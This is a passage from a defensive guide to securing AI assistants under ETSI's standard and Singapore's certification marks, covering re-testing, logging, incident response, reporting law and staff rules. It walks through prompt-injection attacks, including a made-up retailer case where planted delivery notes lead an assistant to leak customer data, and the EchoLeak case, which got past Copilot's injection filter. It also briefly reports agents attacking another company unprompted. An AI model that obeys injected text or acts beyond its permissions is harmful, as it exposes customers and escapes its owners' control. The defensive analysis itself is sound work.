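| 5.4.1-2 | Developer | Treat a major update as a new version and test it again | Recommended |
| 5.4.1-3 | Developer | Help owners evaluate changes, for example with preview access | Recommended |

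The duties are firm before launch and much weaker afterwards. ETSI only recommends that developers re-test after a major update, and does not define "major". Owners may have a stronger duty. A new version is arguably a released model that they intend to use, in which case provision 5.2.3-3 would require them to re-evaluate it. But if the supplier changes the model without notice, owners can neither evaluate the new version nor warn end-users before the update, as provision 5.2.3-4 requires.

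### When the supplier changes the model

A hosted model can change while the retailer's own software stays the same. The supplier might replace the model but keep its name, alter a default setting, or send some requests to a different model. After any of these changes, the retailer's earlier test results are for a system it no longer runs.

Even specialists can miss such a change. Gray Swan labelled some of its tests "without thinking", meaning that the model should answer without first reasoning in writing. But Anthropic had changed the default for its newest models so that they reasoned unless told otherwise, and it had to correct the results in September. The setting can make a large difference. In tests where Opus 5 operated a computer, attacks succeeded 0.18% of the time with thinking and 3.57% without.

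Rerouting requests to another model can matter as much. When a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 may answer instead. In the coding test with the weaker version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, and every successful attack went through it. A customer who tested only direct answers from Fable 5.1 would have missed the weakness.

A newer version is not always safer. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticised Anthropic for putting a reassuring headline on a system card that showed weaker protection against prompt injection. Upgrades can also disrupt instructions that used to work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* tells customers that the model behaves differently from earlier ones, and has sections on approvals and on instructions written for earlier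 models. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), ten weeks after 5.1. An owner that takes every upgrade may need to re-test several times a year.

The retailer's best protection is to use a fixed model version, test the next one on a copy of the assistant with payments disabled, and switch only if the results are acceptable. It can also check daily for unannounced changes. Suppose it sends the same 100 known attacks to the copy each morning, and on average one of them leads the model to request an improper refund. The retailer sets an alarm for four or more improper requests. If nothing has changed, a false alarm will occur about once every eight weeks. If a silent change raises the average to five, the alarm has about a 74% chance of going off on the first morning. The retailer can then send all refunds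 to an employee until it has finished a fuller test.

The retailer should also test its own changes. Rerunning the fixed set of tests may be enough after an edit to the system prompt. A new tool, a wider permission or a new source of outside text requires new attacks, because the old ones did not target it.

### No pass mark

ETSI does not say how many attacks a test should include or how many may succeed. A company could try ten old attacks, record that three worked, and still say it had tested before deployment.

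An owner can set its own pass mark from its risk assessment. The retailer guessed that it might receive 2,000 malicious emails a year. If 300 varied attacks on the refund function all fail, the success rate could still be 1%, or 20 fraudulent refunds a year, which would cost $1,000 at the $50 limit. The retailer can probably accept that. Testing alone cannot give enough assurance against leaks of customer records, which would cost $200,000 each. Even after 3,000 failed attacks, the success rate could still be 0.1%, or two leaks a year if every malicious email targeted the records. The retailer therefore also needs the search restriction, which it can test as ordinary code.

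Small firms may also struggle to find a good tester. In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. One person's template accounted for 63 successful attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The free material from the contest is a poor substitute for a skilled tester. The organisers published their testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open model, but they chose attacks that had failed on every closed model. A small firm that ran those attacks against a rented closed model would probably pass and learn almost nothing. It would do better to share the cost of a skilled tester with other customers of the same software, and have that person concentrate on the few actions that could do serious damage.

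ASD considers reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible" with current methods, but still recommends regular penetration tests and red teaming. It advises testers to run the same prompt many times and to vary the agent's tools, its autonomy and the timing of the test. The advice is sound, but ASD, like ETSI, gives no minimum number of attempts.

But a fixed pass mark, like a prescribed defence, would soon be out of date. If ETSI had required an attack success rate below 3% within 15 tries on Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 5 would have passed in July and failed in September. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the September test also allowed fallback to older models. But attackers' methods do improve, so the test would need updating. Developers could also train a model on the known attacks until it passed, without making it safer against new ones. They might avoid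 contests too, since Anthropic notes that models targeted in a contest usually do worse on the benchmark built from it.

These are objections to a fixed score. A standard could instead set a minimum effort, such as having someone who knows the defences make 300 varied attempts at each harmful action. It could also require the owner to record the model version, settings, number of attempts and every success. A company might still pad the count with near-identical attacks, but an assessor who read a sample would notice.

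## Monitor, respond and report

Tests before release will miss some weaknesses, so the owner also has to detect attacks on the running system and repair the damage. Both require records of the model's inputs and the actions it took next.

### What to log

ETSI requires system owners to log system and user actions so that they can investigate incidents, fix vulnerabilities and show compliance (5.4.2-1). It does not list the details to record. An ordinary server log might show that the retailer's assistant called the model at 14:02 and sent an email at 14:03, but not the text that led to the email. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group, has a much fuller list. The retailer could reduce it to these records:

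| Record | What an investigator learns from it |
|---|---|
| Time and session number | Which events in the mailbox, model and payment system belong together |
| Identity of the customer, employee or agent | On whose behalf the assistant acted |
| Full prompt and version of the system prompt | What text could have influenced the model |
| Retrieved documents and memory notes, with versions | Where hostile text came from |
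| Tool requests and their results | What the assistant did, and to whose records |
| Raw output | What the customer received |
| Model name and version | Which model to use when repeating the events |

The retailer should keep the raw output because running the prompt again may not reproduce it. It should also keep the logs of its mail server and payment provider. An agent's own account of its actions may be wrong, and ASD warns that tools can act outside the part of the system the owner monitors.

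ETSI is weaker on analysing logs than on keeping them. It says only that owners "should" analyse them for anomalies (5.4.2-2), so a company could conform even if it checked its logs only after a customer complained. ETSI also recommends monitoring performance over time (5.4.2-4) and, where it would help, the system's internal states (5.4.2-3), which a customer of a hosted model usually can't see. Owners of agents may want to read these provisions alongside voluntary controls 4.3 and 4.5 of the Singapore agent addendum.

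### How long to keep it

ETSI sets no retention period for logs. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a company that discovers attackers have been exploiting its assistant through prompt injection for three weeks. If the company kept logs for only 14 days, it would have lost the first week's records, including the message that started the attack.

Logs from a small system cost little to store. If the retailer's assistant handles 1,000 emails a week, calls the model five times for each and records 40 kilobytes per call, it produces about 10 gigabytes a year. Coding agents can produce far more. With 200 programmers, 500 calls each per day and 400 kilobytes per call, a company would collect 40 gigabytes every working day. Much of that is repetition, because each call may include the whole conversation so far. ASD notes that such logs are often loosely structured, which makes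 useful evidence hard to extract. Storing each document once and referring to it by number would cut the volume without losing evidence.

Privacy is a stronger reason to delete logs. They contain customers' letters, addresses and complaints, and European data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than needed for its purpose. The retailer might keep the full text for 90 days, then keep only times, identities, document numbers, tool requests and recipients for the rest of a year. It could still trace an old leak, though it might not be able to read the message that caused it.

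### Signs of an attack

The log of a successful injection can look normal, so the owner has to look for unusual patterns, such as mail to a new address, searches across many customers, or near-identical messages from different senders. These patterns can also have innocent explanations. The new address may belong to a courier, a product recall could produce hundreds of similar emails in a morning, and a supplier's model update can change the assistant's behaviour overnight.

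Alarms work better when they respond to events that should never happen. The retailer could add a fictitious customer to its database, with an email address that appears nowhere else. No genuine request should involve that record, so if its details turn up in an outgoing message, something is wrong. This would catch an attacker who copies the whole database, but probably not one who wants a single person's address.

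Responses also need to be fast, because a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before anyone sees the first, as Microsoft points out in its advice on incident response. ASD recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, the retailer's software could stop the assistant from sending email once it has written five times in an hour to an address that is not on any customer's account. If the alarm were false, staff would have to answer emails themselves for an afternoon.

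### The assistant leaks customer data

Suppose the retailer released its assistant as originally designed. The assistant could search every customer's record and email any address, with no automatic limit on outgoing mail. It also kept useful notes between conversations.

- Day 1: an attacker places an order and writes in the delivery notes that the courier needs a copy of every order summary at a certain address.
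- Day 15: the attacker emails to ask about the parcel. The assistant reads the delivery notes, sends a copy and saves the "courier's" request in its memory.
- Days 15 to 20: the assistant follows the saved note while answering other customers, and sends out the details of 40 people a day.
- Day 21: an employee notices 240 messages to an address she doesn't recognise.

An ordinary response plan begins by disconnecting the infected computer or blocking the intruder's network address. Here there is neither, because the attacker used the shop's own order form and mailbox. A malware scan would find nothing. Coalition for Secure AI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems, V 1.0* (2025) makes the same point about threats that work through natural language, and suggests throttling access and filtering outputs instead. It would be simpler and safer for the retailer to stop the assistant from sending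 mail or using its other tools, and have staff take over the inbox. Blocking only the attacker's address would be a mistake, because another note might contain a different one.

Next, the retailer copies the logs, the assistant's memory, the retrieval store and the system prompt, and records the model version. The Coalition lists resetting the memory as a way to contain an incident, but advises making forensic copies first. If an employee clears the memory before copying it, the note that explains the leak is lost. Turning off the tools destroys nothing, so it can safely come before the copying.

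The retailer then revokes the assistant's credentials for the mailbox, customer database, payment provider and model. The attacker may never have seen them, but the assistant could have emailed out any key that appeared in a prompt. Replacing the credentials alone will not end the incident, because the false note is still in the assistant's memory.

To find the hostile text, an investigator starts with the first message to the outside address and uses its session number to look up everything in the prompt. That leads her to the attacker's email and the delivery notes. To test whether the notes caused the message, she can run a copy of the assistant with no live tools. If the copy tries to send the order summary in 30 of 50 runs with the notes and in none of 50 without them, the notes are very probably the cause. One run of each would prove little. She should also search other orders for similar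 requests, including ones worded differently. If she uses a language model for the search, it needs to run in isolation, because the hostile text could manipulate that model too.

Restoring last night's backup would not remove the false memory, because the backup contains it too. The memory backup from day 14 is clean, but the delivery notes have been in the customer database since day 1, and the assistant would learn the same false rule when it next read them. Restoring the database to the day before the order would erase three weeks of sales. The retailer should instead restore the memory from day 14 and delete the delivery notes by hand. If the assistant has saved summaries of recent cases in the retrieval store, the retailer must also delete those written since day 15 and their embeddings. ETSI recommends that owners be able to restore a known good state (5.2.1-3.1), but no single backup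 date provides one for this system.

Before restarting the assistant, the retailer limits its replies to the address on the customer's account and its searches to that customer's records. The retailer also repeats the attack in many wordings, then lets the assistant write only drafts for a week. The Coalition notes that teams can verify a clean state after removing malware, but must check an AI system's behaviour over time. Staff also have to review refunds and other decisions the assistant made from day 15 onward, in case the attacker planted more than one instruction.

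The retailer should tell customers without waiting for any of this. It can use the mail server's log to identify the 240 people and what the attacker received about each, then warn them to expect fake delivery messages that quote real orders. Without such records, it might have to warn everyone in the database. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Insufficient security incident response* gives this reason for collecting prompts, tool calls and retrieved sources in advance. ETSI recommends that contracts with end-users set out how developers and owners will help them after an incident (5.3.1-3).

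### Plan and rehearse

ETSI requires owners and developers to "create, test and maintain" an incident management plan and a recovery plan for the AI system (5.2.2-5). Owners must also adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI (5.2.1-3). A borrowed plan may not be enough. The Coalition's sample playbook for prompt injection first scans for "known adversarial templates" and closes the case if it finds none. The delivery notes read like an ordinary request from a courier, so that playbook would probably have closed the case before anyone investigated.

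The plan should name the person who can switch the assistant off without asking permission, and a security contact at the model's supplier. The Coalition warns that ordinary support staff may not recognise "model producing inconsistent outputs" as a security problem, and recommends discussion exercises every quarter. The retailer would learn more by hiding a harmless instruction in a test order and timing how long staff take to find it.

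### How people report and catalogue AI flaws

Outsiders often find flaws first. Owners and developers must publish a clear policy for reporting vulnerabilities (5.2.2-4). In its policy, the retailer should invite reports of successful manipulation as well as software bugs, and ask for the full conversation, the time and the number of attempts. Without these details, an employee who tries the same message once and sees a normal reply might reject a genuine report.

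For ordinary software, a confirmed flaw usually receives a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which suppliers, customers and scanning tools use. A few AI flaws have one, including EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found that an attacker could steal data by sending an employee one email, even if the employee never opened it.

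The email's instructions appeared to address the employee, which helped them get past Microsoft's injection filter. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it retrieved the email along with internal files. The hidden instructions led the model to put confidential text into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, it sent the text out through a Microsoft service that the browser's security rules allowed. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in 2025 and said no customers had been affected.

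EchoLeak suited the CVE list because it affected a named product and Microsoft could close the route by which data left. The model's tendency to follow instructions in an email doesn't suit the list, because it exists to some degree in every language model, there are no distinct faulty and corrected versions, and a supplier may regard it as a known limitation. MITRE's separate catalogue of weakness types lists it as CWE-1427, but that entry describes a kind of mistake, not a flaw in a particular product. A retailer that scans its software against the CVE list will therefore get no warning if its model becomes easier to manipulate.

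### Legal duties to report

If the retailer has customers in Europe, the law most likely to apply to its leak is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Other duties depend on the kind of organisation. The NIS2 Directive covers important sectors such as energy and health, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms, including most insurers. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) has added reporting duties for manufacturers of software and connected devices. Most of its other obligations start in December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

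| Law | Who reports | Trigger | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisation that decides how to use the data | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| NIS2 | Organisations in listed sectors | Significant incident | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| DORA | Financial firms | Major technology incident | 4 hours after classing it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware |
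| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident | 24 hours after becoming aware |

One event can trigger several of these duties, and Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* warns that their thresholds and recipients differ. All 50 US states have their own breach notification laws.

The GDPR covers any breach of security that leads to unauthorised disclosure of personal data, even by accident, so the retailer has to report the 240 emails whether or not anyone broke into a computer. It has 72 hours from day 21, when it realised that customer data was leaking, and the investigation will probably take longer than that. It must also tell the customers if the risk to them is high. If an injected email leads to $3,000 in fraudulent refunds but exposes no personal data, the retailer may have no duty to tell any regulator.

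The Cyber Resilience Act would not normally apply to the retailer either, because the retailer runs the assistant but does not sell it. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page says the reporting duty falls on manufacturers, although NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* tells "all entities" to report. A company that sells helpdesk software with a built-in assistant could be a manufacturer. Whether the Act covers the hosted part depends on the definition of remote data processing in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024), a copy of the legal text. The manufacturer must have designed the remote software or be responsible for its design, and the product must need it for one of its functions. It is less clear whether a model rented from another company meets this definition.

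The Act's definition of a vulnerability seems broad enough to cover prompt injection. It includes any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, according to Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*. But manufacturers must report an exploited vulnerability only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission (legal text reproduced by Springlex, 2026). A researcher's demonstration, like EchoLeak, would not be enough. It is also unclear who the malicious actor is when an agent attacks another company unprompted, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

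The deadlines are also designed for flaws that can be fixed. The manufacturer must submit a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a corrective measure is available. If a susceptibility has no complete fix, the manufacturer has to decide whether a new filter or a narrower permission counts as a corrective measure. For severe incidents, the final report has a simpler deadline of one month.

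The EU AI Act separately requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. This requirement depends on the harm done, so it can cover failures without an attacker, but a shop's email assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk.

### Missing definitions, data and logs

Organisations define AI security incidents differently. The Coalition's categories include biased outputs, gradual loss of accuracy, and an agent that closes a curtain when someone says "thanks". Singapore's guidance leaves such failures to AI safety. If the retailer has one leak, three successful refund frauds and 200 mistaken refunds in a year, it could count 204 incidents by including every failure, or four by including only attacks. It may have to report one by law. Totals from different organisations are therefore hard to compare.

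The available data is also limited. ASD says industry reports concentrate on misuse of AI platforms and may miss attacks specific to agents. The public AI Incident Database relies on its community for reports, so it misses incidents that victims don't disclose. One reason companies don't disclose them is that they would have to remove personal data from the evidence before sharing it. Until more companies report, the retailer can't replace its guess of 2,000 malicious emails a year with a figure based on other shops' experience.

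Some of the evidence may be on the supplier's computers. The retailer can log its assistant's prompts because its own software assembles them. But when its helpdesk program summarises a message with a built-in AI feature, the supplier assembles the prompt, and the retailer may never see which documents went into it. ETSI makes the system owner responsible for logging and does not require the supplier to hand over its records. Before turning on such a feature, the retailer should ask for a sample log and check whether it could use it to trace a leak.

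## Set rules for employees and advise home users

Access limits and logs do nothing about an employee who copies a client's tax return into a public chatbot on her own phone. To prevent this, an employer has to rely on rules that staff understand and are willing to follow. Home users have no employer to set rules, so they depend on public advice and their supplier's default settings.

### Singapore's clauses on staff

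The Singapore Cyber Essentials mark is a good starting point for staff rules because the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI tools but don't build them. With AI security in scope, its clauses cover three areas:

- Training (A.1.4(c) and (d)). Guidelines for staff should explain how to classify, handle and disclose business-critical data when using AI tools, and should cover the common risks of AI. Where feasible, managers should also learn about trade-offs such as over-reliance on one AI provider.
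- Data (A.3.4(c) and (d)). The employer must assess what would happen if data entered into an AI tool leaked, and must control what staff enter into public tools and the company's own. It must also review AI output for manipulation and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up).
- Reporting (A.4.4(j)). The employer must ensure that staff report AI security concerns and "unexpected AI behaviour".

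The data and reporting clauses are requirements, while the AI training topics are only recommendations. ETSI nearly reverses this. It requires AI content in security training, tailored to each person's role (5.1.1-1 and 5.1.1-1.1), but only recommends encouraging employees to report risks (5.1.2-5.1).

CSA does not define unexpected behaviour. Chatbots make mistakes every day, so without examples staff may report too much or too little. An employer could ask staff to report when a tool takes an action nobody requested, shows someone else's data, or asks for a password.

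### A one-page rule set

The 20-person accountancy firm whose staff use chatbots could turn these clauses into a single page. Staff don't need the right-hand column, which is for the firm's assessor.

| Rule for staff | Clause |
|---|---|
| 1. Use only AI tools on the firm's approved list. To add one, ask the office manager, who will answer within two working days. | A.2.4(h), (j) |
| 2. Enter only public information into public tools. Client information may go into the firm's own AI tool, but payroll files and passwords may not. | A.3.4(d) |
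| 3. Replace names and account numbers with placeholders if the task doesn't need them. | A.1.4(c) |
| 4. Do not install an AI tool, or connect one to email or files, without written approval. | A.4.4(h) |
| 5. Check every statement in AI output against the original. | A.3.4(c) |
| 6. If a call, video or email asks for money or a password, call back on a number you already have. | A.1.4(c) |
| 7. Tell the office manager at once if an AI tool does something you didn't ask for, or if you break a rule by mistake. The firm will not punish you for reporting it. | A.4.4(j) |

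The two-day promise in rule 1 is the firm's own addition, meant to discourage staff from using an unapproved tool while they wait. The UK's NCSC says employees often use unauthorised tools because the approved ones don't meet their needs or policies are unclear or too strict, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’*.

### Three cases

Suppose an accountant wants a summary of a client's 40-page lease. Under rule 2, she would use the firm's own tool, which is the right choice because the address, rent and dates could identify the client to a public chatbot even if she replaced the names with placeholders. Rule 5 works less well, because she can check every statement in the summary and still miss a penalty clause that the tool left out, by accident or because the landlord's side hid an instruction in the file. The firm should add a rule that nobody may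 advise on or sign a document after reading only a summary.

Another employee wants a free assistant that runs in his browser and answers questions about the page he has open. Rule 4 requires him to ask first, and CSA separately recommends removing unnecessary browser extensions. But rule 2 covers only what staff "enter", and the assistant could read the client's bank statement on his screen without him entering any of it. Rule 2 should cover anything staff let a tool read. Rule 4 should also use the words "install or switch on", since an update may add an assistant to a browser the firm already uses. If the firm approves the assistant, it could restrict its use to a separate browser profile that is not logged in to any client account.

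A partner then asks to let an agent read her mailbox and answer routine questions. No staff rule can make this safe, because the agent will read text from strangers however careful she is. The firm would become a system owner, and the decision would no longer be hers alone. According to the technology news site DIGIT, NCSC guidance says a person must be accountable for the decision to deploy an agent and for its access, and organisations should settle this before connecting it to real data. DIGIT reports that the NCSC also warns against relying on prompting alone, so an instruction to "never send anything" is not enough. The firm could let the agent read one folder of routine enquiries and write drafts, but not send them. If the email service can't restrict access that way, the firm should refuse.

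### Whether training changes behaviour

The best evidence on security training concerns phishing emails, and none of the studies described here tested how people use AI tools. The largest experiment, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, was a randomised controlled trial at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees.

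UC San Diego Today's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual course were not significantly less likely to fall for simulated phishing emails. The researchers also tested embedded training, which appears when someone clicks a simulated phishing link. Witts's *Phishing Training Falls Short* puts the overall reduction in phishing rates at 1.7%. One likely reason is that few people read the material. HR Dive reports that about 75% spent a minute or less on the training page, and a third closed it without engaging with it. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least one malicious link, according to SC Magazine UK's *Research*.

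An earlier company study, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), also found that embedded training, as companies commonly run it, was ineffective, and warned of possible harmful side effects. But the type of training may matter. A 2017 experiment by Jensen and colleagues, described in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), compared extra training in rules with mindfulness training, which teaches people to pause and think about a message before acting. Ten days later, the mindfulness group was less likely to give away university passwords than either the rules group or people with no training. This is encouraging, but ten days is short compared with the eight months of the San Diego trial.

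*Singapore phishing drill cuts clicks as training pays* (Tarre, 2026) reports more favourable results from a Singapore exercise that sent over 8,500 simulated phishing emails to staff at nearly 140 businesses in five days. Tarre credits training with the fall in clicks, but KnowBe4, which supported the exercise, sells such training. Clicks could also fall between drills because the emails were easier or because more careful companies signed up. A randomised trial largely avoids both problems.

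The evidence for reporting is stronger than the evidence for training. *Phishing in Organizations* found that one company could detect phishing effectively from employees' reports of suspicious emails, with little extra work for security staff. Arithmetic helps to explain the difference. Suppose a phishing email reaches all 20 people at the accountancy firm, and each independently has a 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 88%. Training that halved each person's chance, a far larger effect than in San Diego, would only reduce this to 64%. But if each person also has a 10% chance of reporting the email, there is an 88% chance that at least one does, and one prompt report lets the firm delete the other copies.

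This favours Singapore's decision to require reporting and only recommend AI training topics. Reporting probably has a smaller advantage for AI tools, though, because only one employee may see a chatbot behave strangely. Pasting a contract into a chatbot also differs from clicking a phishing link, since nobody has tricked the employee. A clear rule might work better when employees know what they are doing than when they are deceived, or worse if the forbidden tool saves them an hour a day. Until someone runs a trial, the firm should spend first on a good approved tool and on blocking risky connections. It can keep the training short and count requests for approval and reports of mistakes. If both counts stay at zero for six months, staff are probably ignoring the page.

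### Singapore's role-play exercise

Employees can also practise responding to an incident. CSA's free toolkits include a card game it developed for this, which it announced when it added AI to the Cyber Essentials mark (CSA, 2025). At the launch, more than 20 guests from small and medium-sized businesses played roles such as owner, communications manager and IT manager. Each team received an incident and a set of possible actions, and had to pick the correct ones.

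CSA's *Cyber Essentials in Action (AI Edition)* describes the current version of the game. Players first review basic concepts with attack and defence cards, then work through an incident using scenario and task cards. Afterwards, they discuss their decisions and any gaps. The game is for business leaders and non-technical staff as well as IT personnel, and one role is the data protection officer. This mix is useful because an AI incident can require different people to switch off a tool, warn customers, and decide whether the law requires a report.

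CSA's example scenarios are ransomware and "AI-enabled attacks", in which attackers use AI against a company. The retailer should add an attack on its own assistant, such as the 240 messages to an unknown address. The facilitator could ask who is allowed to disconnect the assistant, then announce that a colleague trying to help has already cleared its memory. The team would have to work out what evidence was left. CSA says the game improves preparedness and teamwork but cites no trial, so the retailer should treat it as an inexpensive way to find gaps in its plan, not as proof that staff will respond well.

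### Advice for people at home

Public advice on chatbots is mostly about what not to share with them. *Security Tips*, from Malta's national IT agency (MITA), tells people never to share anything they would not want to become public, including health information, passwords and private documents. Get Safe Online, a British non-profit backed by law enforcement agencies, also advises keeping sensitive personal and financial information out of AI tools.

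This advice is safe but hard to follow, because people often want help with those very subjects. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *General AI security for everyday users* offers a more practical option: replacing details with placeholders such as "NAME" and "ACCOUNT NUMBER". Placeholders work well in a letter disputing a bank charge but badly in a question about a medical test, where the sensitive detail is the reason for asking. Someone who decides to ask anyway can at least leave out names and check whether the supplier keeps the conversation or trains on it.

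Agencies are much more cautious about personal agents, especially OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers. It can connect to chat apps, read and write files, and manage calendars, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw*. The Thai agency also cites research by the security company Hudson Rock showing that malware can steal the agent's configuration files, including encryption keys. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) urged that only IT experts use OpenClaw, according to osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines, Urges IT Experts Only to Use OpenClaw*.

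Agents that run in a browser are easier for ordinary people to start using. In a consumer podcast from BSI, Benjamin Bechtloff describes trying one while moving house, as a small experiment connected with his work on agents. Most people who hand a house move to an agent will not have that background. They still control four things:

| Decision | Reasonable minimum | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
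| How to protect the account | A unique password and a second login step, for the chatbot and for the email account that can reset it | A leak at the supplier |
| What to share | Placeholders for personal details, and never a password | Someone recognising a person from the rest of the story |
| Which accounts to connect | Not the main email account or online banking | An agent misusing the accounts it does have |
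| What to approve | Check the recipient and amount of each payment in the bank's own app, and don't run commands you don't understand | A mistake in a step the agent never asks about |

The main email account needs special care because many services reset a forgotten password by emailing a link. An agent that can read the inbox can also read those links, so an instruction hidden in one message could give an attacker access to several other accounts. Someone who wants an agent to arrange a house move could create a new email address for it and give only that address to the removal companies.

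The Isle of Man centre covers part of the last row. It advises people to verify key facts with a trusted source before they click, download, pay or run commands, and to treat code from an AI tool as untrusted unless a knowledgeable person reviews it. Many households have no such person, and approval fatigue can affect people at home too.

### Whether users or suppliers should carry the burden

The European standard mostly offers end-users information. Under Principle 10, system owners must give them accessible guidance on using and configuring the system, explain its limitations and likely failures, and tell them about security updates. Owners must also pass on warnings about threats that developers cannot resolve (5.1.3-2), so a consumer may learn about a prompt injection weakness that the model's developer could not fix. The warning should include recommended actions, but often the only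 effective one is not to connect an account to the system.

ETSI's standard gives end-users one duty, to protect sensitive data (5.2.1-4), but this duty is a poor fit for people at home. ETSI's examples are training and test data, which consumers rarely hold. Consumers also have no reason to claim conformity with the standard, so nobody will check whether they meet it.

One can reasonably argue that users should have a proper baseline, because a supplier can't tell whether a pasted letter is confidential or whether the person pasting it has permission to share it. Only the user knows which email account can unlock their other accounts. A short list of the decisions only users can make would be more useful than general warnings to "stay alert".

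But users are badly placed to judge most of the technical risks. If embedded training barely changed how hospital employees handled phishing, a leaflet is unlikely to teach people at home to recognise a hidden instruction they may never see. CSA notes in the Cyber Essentials mark that manufacturers' default settings often favour ease of use and that attackers can easily exploit them. China's CNCERT similarly criticised OpenClaw's weak defaults and high permissions, according to ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026). UK Defence Journal reports that Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC argues developers should build safeguards into agents from the start, because detecting problems afterwards will not be enough.

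Singapore already takes this approach with home routers. It will raise their minimum security label to Level 2 by the end of 2027, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Tightens Cybersecurity Requirements*, so households don't have to assess each router themselves. Agents are harder to regulate this way because a router does much the same job in every home, while the right permissions for an agent depend on what its user wants done. An agent without email access is safe from malicious emails, but a user who wants help with email will probably grant it access.

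Suppliers should still carry most of the burden, because a default protects everyone who never opens the settings. A consumer agent could start with read-only access, require payments to be approved outside the chat window, and let connections expire after 30 days. Users would then make only the few decisions that depend on their own circumstances. Suppliers may resist because each restriction makes their product less convenient than a competitor's, which is a good reason to set the same minimum for all. The European standard sets no such minimum, since none of its provisions mentions default settings.

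Open-source agents are the hardest case. ETSI describes system owners as businesses and organisations, so a person who installs OpenClaw on a laptop does not seem to be one. She is an end-user with no system owner to give her the guidance and warnings in Principle 10. ETSI also accepts that some of developers' duties apply less to systems built on open-source models. Safe defaults in the software would still protect her, at least until she changed them.

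## Prove that the baseline is met

A customer, insurer or regulator may want evidence that an organisation secures its AI systems. A certificate can help, but its value depends on which systems the assessor examined, whether anyone tested the controls, and how long ago this was done. Singapore's national certificates, for example, have covered AI since April 2025.

### Singapore's two marks

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) runs a basic certificate, the Cyber Essentials mark, and a more demanding one, the Cyber Trust mark. The table draws on both certification documents and CSA's *Certification for the Cyber Trust mark*.

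| | Cyber Essentials | Cyber Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Organisations with little security expertise, which usually buy AI tools | Organisations with higher risks or more resources, which may train their own models |
| Basis | A fixed list of measures | The organisation's own risk assessment, with five tiers |
| What the assessor checks | The organisation's self-assessment, in a desktop review | Documents, and whether the measures are in place and effective |
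| Valid for | Two years | Three years, with a yearly audit |

For Cyber Essentials, the applicant fills in a template and an assessor from an approved company verifies it. The assessor may inspect documents and other evidence of how the applicant designed its measures. The applicant has to meet every requirement but can ignore the recommendations. The accountancy firm could satisfy the clause on controlling what staff enter into public AI tools by showing its one-page rule set and a list of blocked websites. A desktop review is unlikely to reveal whether staff follow the rules.

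Two years is also a long time for an AI system, since a supplier working at the pace of Anthropic's latest release would bring out about ten versions before the certificate expired. Cyber Essentials only recommends testing software updates for compatibility, and its wording on updates doesn't mention AI.

A helpdesk supplier's Cyber Essentials mark is evidence about the supplier's own security practices. It doesn't show how well the supplier's AI assistant resists attack, because CSA did not design Cyber Essentials to certify products.

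### The AI column, clause by clause

Cyber Essentials lists its clauses in four columns: "classical" cybersecurity, cloud services, operational technology (computers that control physical equipment) and AI. A hash sign in one of the last three columns means the classical rule applies there unchanged. In the March 2025 edition, 13 of the 75 clauses have separate wording for AI.

| Part of the mark | Clauses | With AI wording | Subject of the AI wording |
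|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 2 | Staff guidelines and training |
| Hardware and software | 12 | 3 | Inventory and approval of AI tools |
| Data | 5 | 3 | Data entering and leaving AI tools |
| Virus and malware protection | 10 | 1 | Reports of unexpected AI behaviour |
| Access control | 16 | 1 | Inventory of AI accounts |
| Secure configuration | 10 | 2 | Settings where AI tools run, and audit logs |
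| Software updates | 4 | 0 | None |
| Backup | 9 | 0 | None |
| Incident response | 4 | 1 | AI scenarios in the response plan |
| Total | 75 | 13 | |

Nine of the 13 clauses with wording specific to AI contain an AI requirement, and the other four only recommend measures or give options. By comparison, 41 clauses have wording specific to operational technology and 21 have wording specific to cloud services. The April 2026 update may have changed these counts.

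A hash sign doesn't always indicate a gap. The general rule that organisations must remove dormant accounts works as well for a chatbot login as for an email account. The least-privilege rule works less well. It limits employees to the information and systems they need for their jobs, and a similar clause covers contractors. The retailer's email assistant is neither an employee nor a contractor, so its original design, which could search every customer's record, might pass.

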